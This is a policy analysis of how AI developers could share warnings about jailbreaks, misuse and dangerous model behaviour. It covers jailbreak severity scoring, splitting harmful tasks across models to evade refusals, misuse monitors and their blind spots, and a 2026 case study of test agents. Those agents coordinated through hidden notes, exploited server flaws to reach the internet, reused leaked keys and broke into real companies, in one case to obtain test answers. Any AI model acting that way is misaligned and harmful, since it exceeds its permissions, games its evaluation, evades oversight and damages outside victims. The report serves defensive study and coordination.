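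When raters judge how much a jailbreak helps attackers, they can reasonably discount help that other models give to anyone who asks. Discounting help that attackers can get only by jailbreaking those other models causes a problem. Suppose one technique jailbreaks three equally capable models, from Companies A, B and C. Company A could argue that the jailbreak of its model adds nothing because attackers can already get the same help from B and C, and those companies could say the same about A. All three would rate the jailbreak at zero, although none of the models would help the attacker if its safeguards worked. To avoid this, raters could compare a jailbroken model only with what other models do when they aren't jailbroken.

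Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are also the ones most worth sharing. 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for reports of weaknesses in AI models, gives them extra credit. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of tested companies that the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models, R is the share of subject areas it can be adapted to, and F is the fidelity of the model's output. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 out of 10. It affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subject areas, and has an average fidelity of 80%.

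The formula has no term for what attackers can already do, so a jailbreak used to find Log4Shell would score the same today as in 2021, all else being equal. It therefore can't replace the CJS scale, but it can be used to estimate how likely Company B is to have the same problem, which the scale doesn't cover.

Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak's rating can also fall when the overall danger has not. A jailbreak that scored 4 for capability gain last year may score 0 this year because a free tool now does the same thing. Fixing the jailbreak is then less urgent, but attackers as a whole are better equipped. A government that used these ratings to track the overall danger could miss that attacks were becoming easier.

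### Two raters, two answers

Experts can disagree about how severe a flaw is even when they use CVSS, which has been in use for about two decades. In November 2026 the security firm Calif published a flaw called Java4Shell in OpenJDK, software that runs most Java applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Java4Shell Vulnerability Allows Remote Attacks on Major Java Apps* reports that Oracle, which helps maintain OpenJDK, rated the flaw 8.1, or high, while Calif rated it 9.2, or critical. The two companies used different versions of CVSS, which may explain some or all of the gap, but a customer who saw only Oracle's rating would have thought the flaw less urgent than one who saw only Calif's.

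Jailbreak raters have more room to disagree, because they have to judge questions like whether a model "significantly" speeds up an expert. They may also have different information. The researcher who found the jailbreak knows how long that took, while the company that owns the model can search its logs to see whether anyone else has used it. The Forum could measure how much raters disagree by asking its members to rate the same twenty jailbreaks separately and publishing how often they agreed.

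Even if everyone agreed on a jailbreak's severity rating for Company A's model, that rating might be wrong for Company B's. The same technique could do more damage on a more capable model or fail against different safeguards. Severity also depends on what the model is connected to. Jailbreaking an agent with access to a company's customer records is more dangerous than jailbreaking a chatbot that can only produce text. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks companies should judge severity by consequences such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone.

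Company B should therefore use the sender's rating to decide how soon to test the jailbreak, then rate its own model from the results.

Both scales cover only cyber jailbreaks, so a company that learns of a jailbreak for biological weapons can't use them to rate it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to extend the work to other catastrophic risks. Biological jailbreaks would probably be harder to rate. A tester can run a computer attack against a spare machine in an afternoon, but checking whether a model's instructions would produce a dangerous virus is slow, risky and in many places illegal. The scales also don't rate harmful things a model does without a jailbreak or a user's request.

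### Developers as judges of their own models

The company that owns a model often has reasons to score a jailbreak low. A high score embarrasses it and can delay a product, and after the Fable 5 episode a company might also fear losing access to its market. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level helps because managers can't have a CJS-3 reduced to a CJS-1 after the scoring. But the rule applies only to the provisional level, so an owner can still give low scores on the axes that determine it. The capability gain score matters most, since a zero there ends the process.

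FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release. Adam Gleave, who runs it, and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards, and don't promise to act. Researchers without FAR.AI's contacts at developers do worse. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

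This account comes from people who find jailbreaks for a living and benefit if companies take jailbreaks more seriously. Developers may sometimes be right to contest a rating, because they can check whether the model's answers are correct, and a researcher hoping for a payment has a reason to exaggerate. But outsiders can't tell which disputes the developers should have won, because companies often grade reports against unpublished rubrics.

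Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision, and published totals would include it. The totals could show how often companies disagreed with the experts without revealing the jailbreaks. A developer might resist because a written record that it knew about a severe jailbreak could help people who later sue it for negligence.

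No developer seems to have answered the article publicly, but Google had already said that it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right solution, because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It prefers users to report problems inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree that fixes must take so long, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. They also tried Google's reporting tools and found that they could complain about a particular answer but couldn't describe a jailbreak method. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak is rated more serious if it has no quick fix.

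Repair times are easier to dispute when no rule connects them to severity. CrowdSec notes that US federal agencies have 72 hours to fix the highest-risk software flaws that attackers are exploiting on publicly exposed systems. AI developers could agree on a similar limit for CJS-4 jailbreaks, although some might require temporarily blocking the affected uses while engineers work on a proper fix.

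Secrecy agreements can also keep a warning from reaching other companies it concerns. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes that pay researchers for jailbreaks related to biological, chemical and similar weapons, but participants must promise not to disclose their findings without permission. If a researcher finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model, it is unclear whether she may tell that company, so she may have to rely on the first company to pass the warning on. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 doesn't pay researchers, but it has no secrecy agreement and explicitly lets them report a jailbreak to every other developer it affects.

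## Could shared indicators reveal preparation for a mass-casualty attack?

People who plan violence sometimes tell a chatbot about it. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff debated whether to call the police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account instead. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police named her.

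Infostart's *Rajtaütöttek a rendőrök, pedig „csak egy chatbottal beszélgetett”* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a Florida case in which a woman told Claude she was planning a shooting at a sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, a reviewer judged it serious, and Anthropic called the police, who arrested her.

In both cases one company had enough evidence to raise the alarm alone. Another developer's warning would be more useful when each company sees only part of a plan, and the most dangerous such plan might be to make a biological weapon. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that OpenAI had banned users who asked about biological weapons and poisons but had not told the police about them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* adds that Claude, Gemini and Grok had received similar requests. But people familiar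 with the exchanges could not say whether the users were trying to make weapons or just testing the chatbots, according to Mediafax's *ChatGPT a oferit instrucțiuni despre crearea armelor biologice*, a Romanian account of the same investigation. Sharing would help if a second company's records could show which they were doing.

### Why a dangerous request is hard to recognise

A dangerous request has no fixed form to hash, unlike the propaganda videos in GIFCT's database. Someone can ask for the same information while claiming to be a nurse or a novelist, in English or Portuguese, and the answer will be just as useful to them. A classifier based on a request's meaning handles rewording much better, but it can still only infer why the person is asking.

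Splitting a request between models makes that guess much harder. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) described this problem early. Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly malicious. An attacker can give the difficult part to a strong model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy part to a weaker model that doesn't. The researchers tested this on 300 tasks that involved writing code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus received only requests that looked innocent, so it had nothing to refuse, and Llama 2 70B did the rest. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone. This was one of the largest gains the researchers found, the models are now old, and another AI model marked the results, but the method doesn't depend on those particular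 models.

The company with the strong model would therefore have nothing to warn others about, although the company with the weak model might see the malicious part if the attacker used its service at all.

Later researchers have tried to detect split requests by looking at more of what a user does. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that searches many separate conversations for clusters of harmful questions, but split requests often evaded it too. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 versions of monitors on about 6,200 conversations, many of them simulated. Monitors that judged what the AI agent did, and not just what people said to it, were good at telling harmful split tasks from harmless ones. But every monitor was poor at raising the alarm between the agent's first harmful step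 and the completion of the task. A company that detects misuse late can still ban the customer, but its warning will reach other companies after the customer has completed the task.

Real companies may also be slow. In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government, pretended to plan attacks using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that they got useful information from each chatbot within 12 hours of testing. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots gave any advantage over ordinary internet searches, a comparison the GAO had not made.

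### Putting the parts together

The best technical argument for sharing is that two companies' records together can reveal a plan that neither company could see alone. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a similar idea within one service by combining evidence from a user's separate conversations. Experts list the parts that an attack requires, such as a fake login page and the code to send emails for a phishing attack. A model then reads the answers the user received in each conversation and marks the parts they contained. Parts stay marked, so the user can't hide them by having harmless conversations afterwards. The system flags the user when he has collected enough parts.

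They compared this with two other detectors on 336 user histories, which they assembled from real ChatGPT conversations and simulated attacks. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| What the detector examined | Attacks caught, out of 168 | False alarms, out of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 75 | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages together | 121 | 7 |
| Every part the user had collected | 126 | 6 |

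In one study, a system that combined a user's conversations caught 51 more attacks than reading them separately did, but it also raised three more false alarms. The study covered only phishing and a simple incendiary weapon, so the improvement might be smaller for biological weapons, where experts could disagree about which parts matter. The system also can't detect an attack whose parts nobody has listed.

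Two companies could in principle combine their records in the same way. Suppose an attack has five parts and the system flags anyone who has at least three:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's record | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 2 |
| Company B's record | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Both records together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 |

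Neither company would flag this customer on its own, but they would if they shared information. Isak and Dressman did not test attacks that use several developers' models, which they left for future work. They followed one user ID at a time and assumed that the attacker kept to one account.

The companies would also have to decide whose records to combine. Company A has no particular reason to suspect a customer with two parts out of five, and neither does Company B. To find him, they would have to compare records on everyone who had collected any part, including huge numbers of students and engineers. Private set intersection could identify the customers they have in common without revealing the others, but the companies would still be exchanging information about people who had done nothing wrong. The attacker could avoid a match by using a different email address and payment card at each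 company.

### How much does a second flag add?

A company would more realistically share information only about customers its detector has already flagged. Whether this helps depends on how often two companies flag the same innocent people.

Suppose 100 million people use both Company A and Company B, and ten of them are planning an attack. Each company's detector catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. Company A therefore flags nine planners and about 10,000 innocent people. Company A then asks Company B which of these people Company B has also flagged.

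| Who has been flagged | Planners | Innocent people | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Company A | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Flagged by both, if their mistakes are independent | 8.1 | 1 | 89% |
| Flagged by both, if Company B also flags 30% of the people Company A wrongly flagged | 8.1 | 3,000 | 0.27% |

If the two companies' mistakes are independent, both will wrongly flag about one person in 100 million (0.01% of 0.01%), so almost everyone they both flag is planning an attack. But if one company repeats 30% of the other's mistakes, the people they both flag include about 370 innocent people for every planner.

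The results differ so much because of how far each flag shifts the odds that a customer is a planner. Before anyone is flagged, those odds are about 1 to 10 million. A planner is 9,000 times as likely as an innocent person to be flagged (0.9 ÷ 0.0001), so Company A's flag multiplies the odds by 9,000. An independent flag from Company B multiplies them by 9,000 again. In the last row, Company B flags 90% of the planners and 30% of the innocent people on Company A's list, so its flag multiplies the odds by only three.

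Legitimate scientists are one reason the same mistakes would repeat. A virologist developing a vaccine might ask both companies' models similar questions, and both detectors would flag her for the same reason. The second flag would add little evidence that she is planning an attack. Novelists who write about epidemics would also be flagged repeatedly, as would people who test chatbots' safeguards, since they often test several chatbots.

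The 30% is invented, but the real figure would have to be very low for two flags to be strong evidence. Half of the people flagged twice would be planners only if Company B wrongly flagged just eight or so of the 10,000 people Company A had wrongly flagged.

The detectors in the example are also much more accurate than those in the research. Isak and Dressman's system wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless histories. Some of those histories were failed attacks, so ordinary customers might cause fewer false alarms. Pramod and colleagues compared monitors at a false alarm rate of up to 10%, and noted that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark. If Company A wrongly flagged 10% of its customers, its list would contain ten million innocent people.

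Sharing could also make companies' mistakes less independent. Forum members have used their agreement to develop common test questions about risky biology. If two companies train their detectors on the same questions, both may catch more planners, but both are also more likely to wrongly flag the same virologist. Company B should record its own judgement before it sees Company A's, so that the first flag doesn't influence the second.

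Even so, a list on which 0.27% of the people are planners could be useful if companies used it to decide whom to investigate. If each case took an hour, two full-time investigators could review all 3,008 people in a year. Company A's original list would take more than three times as long. If the companies instead reviewed everyone whom either of them had flagged, they would expect to find 9.9 of the ten planners rather than 8.1, but they would have about 17,000 innocent people to rule out.

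Reporting everyone on either list to the police would be a mistake. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, though its investigators wanted to refer far more. The company argued that doing so could cause harm, such as distress to a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced. OpenAI has a reason to defend its past decisions, but the example supports its concern about referring many more people, because the police would have to visit hundreds of innocent people to find each planner.

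Sharing would work best against careless people. A teenager in Texas reportedly used ChatGPT to role-play a shooting at his school, and uploaded a map of the building and photographs of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and employees know of no violence he has since committed. If a second company had seen him say similar things, the two companies together might have judged that the danger was serious enough to report, or that it was a fantasy. Mother Jones reports that threat assessment specialists have seen urgent cases involving other chatbots, so a second company will sometimes have relevant information.

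### Warnings that teach the method

A useful warning about a biological weapon may contain some of the information that made a customer dangerous. If a developer explains exactly how the customer split his request into parts and which answers helped him, anyone who obtains the warning can do the same. Even a vague warning can draw attention to a method few people had considered.

The Frontier Model Forum faced a similar problem with the results of safety tests. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three levels of disclosure. It was written for test results, but a company could apply the same levels to a warning about misuse:

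| Who receives the information | What the brief would usually allow | What a misuse warning might include |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The general subject and main findings | Customers are splitting up biology requests to get past safeguards |
| Trusted networks, including other developers | Detailed threat models and test methods | The type of project and the signs to look for |
| Only those who need the information to act | Specific weaknesses in a model | The prompts that worked |

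The middle level would be enough for Company B to start looking for similar customers, but it would probably need the prompts to check whether its own model had the same weakness. The brief says developers and national security bodies could receive such details if they need them to make a decision. It also suggests sharing a weakness more widely once the company has fixed it, or after a set time, such as 12 months. But fixing Company A's model does not protect Company B's, so Company A should also ask whether other models are still vulnerable.

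A company could also share a test instead of the method. Company A would turn what it had learned into a set of questions and give them to an independent laboratory. The laboratory would try them on Company B's model and report how many the model answered. Company B would learn whether its model had a problem without receiving instructions for exploiting it.

DNA-synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have tried something similar. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), from a US consortium of biological engineers, describes NIST's test set of 1,000 short sequences, half dangerous and half harmless. NIST gave some of them, without labels, to companies that make screening software. It suggested that a screening system should catch at least 95% of the dangerous sequences and classify at least 75% of all sequences correctly. An earlier version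 of the test set had caused confusion, because NIST expected the software to flag every sequence unique to a regulated organism, while its developers had deliberately ignored those that posed no danger. AI developers would probably disagree even more about which questions are dangerous.

The questions still need protection. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* withheld its full set of biology questions because releasing it could spread harmful information, and the GAO withheld its prompts for a similar reason. The Frontier Model Forum has said it wants to give the wider AI safety field access to some resources that are too sensitive to publish.

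*AI Security Priorities* suggests removing identifying details from incident reports, combining several reports, and restricting who can read them. These measures work well for describing a method of misuse but are less useful for finding a particular person, because another company can't search for a customer without some detail that identifies him. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) recognises that people could misuse "legitimately accessed" models to create biological weapons, but the Forum's sharing agreement may not let members identify a paying customer who does so.

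### What DNA-synthesis companies do with refused orders

DNA-synthesis companies have dealt with many of the same difficulties for longer than AI developers have. Most of their customers are honest, a few legitimately need dangerous material, and someone planning an attack could try several companies. The companies check who the customer is and compare every order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order contains a dangerous sequence, the company is supposed to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. A registration to work with dangerous organisms is strong evidence of a legitimate use, but a list of publications usually needs other evidence to support it.

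Under the original rules of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, members were to keep their records for at least eight years and could refuse an order and notify the authorities, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Members have a way to share information with each other, but EBRC reports that they use it "very rarely". Companies do not want to show competitors their customers' details, which can reveal confidential research.

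At workshops EBRC held in 2024 with companies, researchers and officials, some participants worried that an attacker could order parts of a dangerous sequence from different companies and assemble them. Detecting this would require combining order records from across the industry. The participants agreed that the concern was valid but gave it low priority, because combining the records would be difficult and would compromise customers' confidentiality. They also discussed having a neutral organisation run a central store of suspicious orders. The store could help detect split orders and warn companies about suspicious customers, but participants doubted that companies would contribute to it.

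This is discouraging for AI developers, because companies that have a clear reason and a way to share information about orders they refused still rarely do so. This may be partly because few orders are truly suspicious, but the participants' doubts about storing the information centrally suggest that reluctance explains much of it.

Companies also differ in what they tell the authorities. US companies can report an order to a local FBI specialist in weapons of mass destruction, but they decide largely by intuition. Workshop participants disagreed about a customer who stops replying when a company asks why he wants a dangerous sequence. Some thought the company should report him, since he might be looking for a supplier that asks fewer questions. Others thought he might just have missed an email. A company that is unsure can discuss the order with the FBI without naming the customer. An AI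 developer could likewise consult another developer without naming the user before deciding whether it had good enough reasons to share the name.

Screening also fails if the customer can find a company that doesn't do it, even when the companies that do screen warn each other. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA-synthesis company Ansa Biotechnologies, warns that companies that don't screen may win the orders that others refuse. His company already pays for screening and would benefit if its competitors had to, but the incentive he describes is real.

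A DNA company can achieve more by refusing an order than an AI developer can by banning a customer, because the developer may have already answered the customer's questions. The DNA company still has the material and can hold it while someone checks the customer's laboratory. It can also compare the ordered sequence with known dangerous ones, although Gammack warns that AI may help people redesign sequences or split them into parts that look harmless.

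AI developers could still copy the way DNA companies verify scientists. OpenAI already has programmes that give approved researchers fewer automated restrictions. If two developers recognised each other's approvals, they could leave most legitimate scientists off their lists of suspects, and they would mainly be exchanging information about people they trusted. If this reduced the repeated mistakes in the earlier example from 30% to 3%, the list would contain about 300 innocent people instead of 3,000. Planners would then make up 2.6% of the list, roughly ten times their earlier share.

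DNA companies have considered a similar certificate for trusted customers. Critics at the EBRC workshops said it would make those customers a target for phishing and favour research groups with more money. An attacker could also use a stolen certificate to pose as a trusted customer, so companies would still need to watch approved accounts for unusual behaviour.

### Models on private machines

All of these methods fail if the customer runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on his own computer, where no company can see what he does. The developer also can't take back the customer's copy.

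An attacker may also find the safeguards of open-weight models easier to remove. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that these safeguards were about 15 times easier to defeat than those of closed models. Open-weight models may still be less capable than the best closed ones, so an attacker might need a monitored service for the hardest parts of his plan. Better sharing between closed-model developers could then slow him down, as long as open models remained less capable.

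But splitting weakens this advantage. If the weak model in the attack that Jones and colleagues described runs on the attacker's own computer, no company can see the most incriminating part of the conversation. Company A and Company B could combine everything they know about the attacker and still find only that he is a customer interested in biology.

Sharing information could help more before a model is released. If Company A discovers that its model can give serious help with a biological weapon, a developer about to release an open-weight model of similar ability needs to know most urgently, because it can still test its model, train it differently or withhold its weights. Many developers of open-weight models do not belong to the Forum, so they might not get the warning.

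After an open-weight model is released, public authorities may have a better chance than AI companies of noticing a plot. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that national security agencies track the misuse of open-weight models, exchange intelligence across borders and practise responding to biological attacks. Neither AI companies nor agencies can read what someone types into a privately run model, but that person may still need equipment, biological material or DNA made to order. A supplier might notice an odd order, such as dangerous material going to an address with no laboratory. That evidence would be much more independent of an AI company's flag than a flag from a second chatbot would be.

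## Could the same channels warn that a model is acting dangerously?

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face without any user asking them to. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google also said their models had got into outside companies' systems during tests. These incidents are a good test of whether developers can warn one another about dangerous model behaviour, because some of the companies have published who learned what, and when.

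### Two months of signs

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could hack. The agents had reduced safeguards and were not allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared systems and got online. They attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

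OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, shows that the trouble began in May. An agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it to an internal server that supplied software packages. Others found the note there and added their own. Around 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team saw both the notes and some of the forbidden internet use.

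On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after their activity had crashed the server, OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the server down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents were passing notes again, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines.

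OpenAI handled the flaw in the server much better than it handled the agents' behaviour. It told JFrog, the company that makes the server software, about the flaw on 6 July, one day after finding the damage. But the managers in charge of incident response did not yet know how significant the notes were. It is clear whom to tell about a software flaw, and there is a routine for telling them. Nobody had a comparable routine for reporting that agents were cooperating to get around their restrictions, so the news didn't reach the right people even inside OpenAI.

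### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm went off at OpenAI. The following day its investigators found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had saved, and called Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents used for storage.

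There was no customer account to trace, but these agents left ordinary indicators, which the two companies used to connect their cases within a day. If Hugging Face had known the server's name by 16 July and shared it through an exchange that OpenAI searched, OpenAI might have traced the attack up to four days sooner.

On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped the tests only after that day's alarm.

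### How long each warning took

Most of the other cases came from tests run by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv that several developers hire to find out what their models can do. Irregular gave each model a fictional company to attack, in an environment that was connected to the internet, although everyone thought it was sealed.

| Case | Event | Discovery | Notice to victims | Notice to other developers | Public disclosure |
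|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 20 July | No private notice on record | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | Through Irregular, late July | 30 July |
| OpenAI models, Irregular's tests | Not published | By 29 July | Date not published | Through Irregular, late July | 4 August |
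| OpenAI and another developer's models, UK government tests | From 25 July | 28 July | Date not published | OpenAI heard on 3 August | By 4 August |
| Meta model, one company | Not published | Not published | Not published | Through Irregular, late July | 5 August |
| Google model, three companies | May | Not published | Date not published | Through Irregular, late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI agents, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (reported) | Not published | 10 September (reported) | No private notice on record | September |

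The fifth column's entries for Irregular are based on the company's statement that it told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported this statement. It is unclear how much the company told each laboratory about the others.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the earliest incidents were in April and that the company found all three on 24 July. The first therefore went unnoticed for at least 85 days, counting from 30 April. Anthropic then took three days to contact the victims and another three to tell the public. Even a perfect channel between developers could have shortened only those last six days, because developers can't share incidents they haven't noticed.

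Anthropic at first reached two of the three victim organisations, and they had not detected the intrusions either. One of the break-ins gave a model access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The Google case was slow for a different reason. Irregular had told the developers by the end of July, but the public heard about Gemini's break-ins seven weeks later, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. If the reported dates are right, twelve weeks passed between the breach of an Australian government website and the government learning of it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* lists that breach among several episodes that OpenAI disclosed around the time it paused training its most capable models.

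### Did anyone use a private channel?

The clearest warning from one developer to another was OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic read this and began searching its own records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified its three incidents by the next day.

OpenAI's first announcement was short and partly provisional, and the full technical report followed five weeks later. But Anthropic needed only the general point that models might be reaching the internet from places that were supposed to be sealed. Developers could therefore send such a warning in two stages, with a sentence or two on the first day and the details when they have them.

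Irregular was the other documented link. Anthropic contacted it on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular also communicated about related incidents at other laboratories. So information passed privately from one competitor's case to another's, through a contractor that worked for all of them.

No public record shows anyone using the Frontier Model Forum's channel for these incidents. OpenAI's announcements of 21 July and 4 August, Anthropic's post and Irregular's account don't mention the Forum. The channel may still have been used, because the members' exchanges are confidential and the companies had little reason to describe them while explaining break-ins. The agreement may well allow warnings about incidents like these, since the Forum counts "model autonomy" as a capability of concern.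 The Forum could settle whether the channel was used by publishing the date its members first heard privately about each incident.

Some signs suggest that the existing arrangements were not good enough. OpenAI said in August that it would work on clearer processes for notifying others of incidents, and that it planned to bring together government institutes, independent testers and other developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for clearer ways to coordinate between organisations. Neither change would be needed if the existing arrangements worked well, although a private channel may have been in use but been too slow or too narrow.

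### Would an earlier warning have prevented the later cases?

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all used Irregular and all belong to the Forum. A single message through the Forum in April, asking members to check whether Irregular's test machines could reach the internet, would have gone to every developer known to have had the problem. It might have prevented Google's models from breaking into three companies in May.

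As far as the record shows, nobody was in a position to send a warning. Anthropic did not find its April incident until July, and Google has not said when it first learned what Gemini had done. If Google knew in May, a warning could have protected anyone who used the same tests in June and July. But if it learned from Irregular in late July, it had nothing to share before then.

A warning to Irregular would have been more useful than a warning to any one developer. When Irregular disabled the faulty test, it protected every customer, including any that had not heard of the problem. Competing developers who receive a warning each have to act on it separately.

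To show that an early warning would have prevented later break-ins, investigators would need four sets of dates:

- when each developer's models ran the faulty tests
- when each break-in happened
- when anyone at Irregular or a developer first saw signs of one
- when Irregular closed the connection to the internet

A warning could have stopped any break-ins that came after the first sign. If they all came before it, faster sharing would have made no difference, and the developers needed better monitoring instead.

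Irregular has published almost none of this. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that the company did not say how many incidents there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the lack of dates and said an outside reader could not check any of Irregular's account.

Irregular and Anthropic describe the fault differently, which affects what a warning should have included. Irregular traces the problem to a single test, in which the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. In one, Claude published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. A developer warned only about the shared name would have checked that name and missed the package. The broader warning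 about internet access would have covered all of Anthropic's cases.

### A warning that arrived and did not help

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, began a hacking test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public warning. The models still went beyond the limits of the test. AISI identified 19 events, of which two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. Muncaster reported that AISI had found such activity by both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

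AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet to let the agents download tools as a real attacker would, so a warning about leaky test environments would have seemed irrelevant. AISI needed a warning about behaviour, namely that an agent told to capture a target may treat anything it can reach as part of the exercise. AISI told the agents which systems were off limits but not how they were allowed to use the internet, and it later named that omission as a possible cause.

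In one of the two OpenAI events, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left where anyone could find it. OpenAI's agents had similarly reused keys left by earlier ones. A warning should therefore list whatever the model left behind, including accounts, files and passwords, so that others can remove or block them. Developers already know how to exchange that kind of information.

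AISI responded well once its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, containing the activity within about an hour. AISI informed OpenAI six days later.

### What the warning must contain

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Muncaster that a misbehaving agent often leaves no signature to match and no fix to install. The recipient has to work out whether its own models might do something similar in its own systems. For that it needs to know at least six things, which Anthropic's report on its most serious incident mostly supplies:

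| The recipient needs to know | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|
| Which model, with which safeguards | Claude Opus 4.7, with its safety training but without the filters and monitoring that protect the public version |
| The task | Find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company |
| Its permissions | Its instructions said it had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where to look |
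| What it did | Attacked a real company with the same name, took login details and reached a database |
| How someone noticed | A search of old records, prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
| Whether it recurs | Four runs attacked the same company |

Leaving out any one of these could mislead the recipient. A recipient who doesn't know what the permissions were might think Claude escaped from a sealed environment, when it used an open connection that nobody knew about. The recipient might also assume that its own alarms would catch the same thing, unless it is told how Anthropic noticed, since no alarm caught this.

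A model's written reasoning is also useful. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped because of it. Mythos 5, which uploaded the software package, noted early on that doing so on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It cited the date on the computers, 2026, as evidence that they were fake. In the last incident, an internal test model concluded that its target was real and stopped. A recipient could use these differences to write a test in which its own model finds evidence, partway through a task, that the target is real.

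Three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better, as Anthropic acknowledges. The models also had different tasks.

The rate at which the behaviour recurs is especially easy to misread. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Suppose the true rate is exactly one in 10,000, and a recipient repeats the test 1,000 times. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

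1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The recipient would probably not see the behaviour and might conclude that its model is safe. It would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Searching old records, as Anthropic did, is likely to be cheaper.

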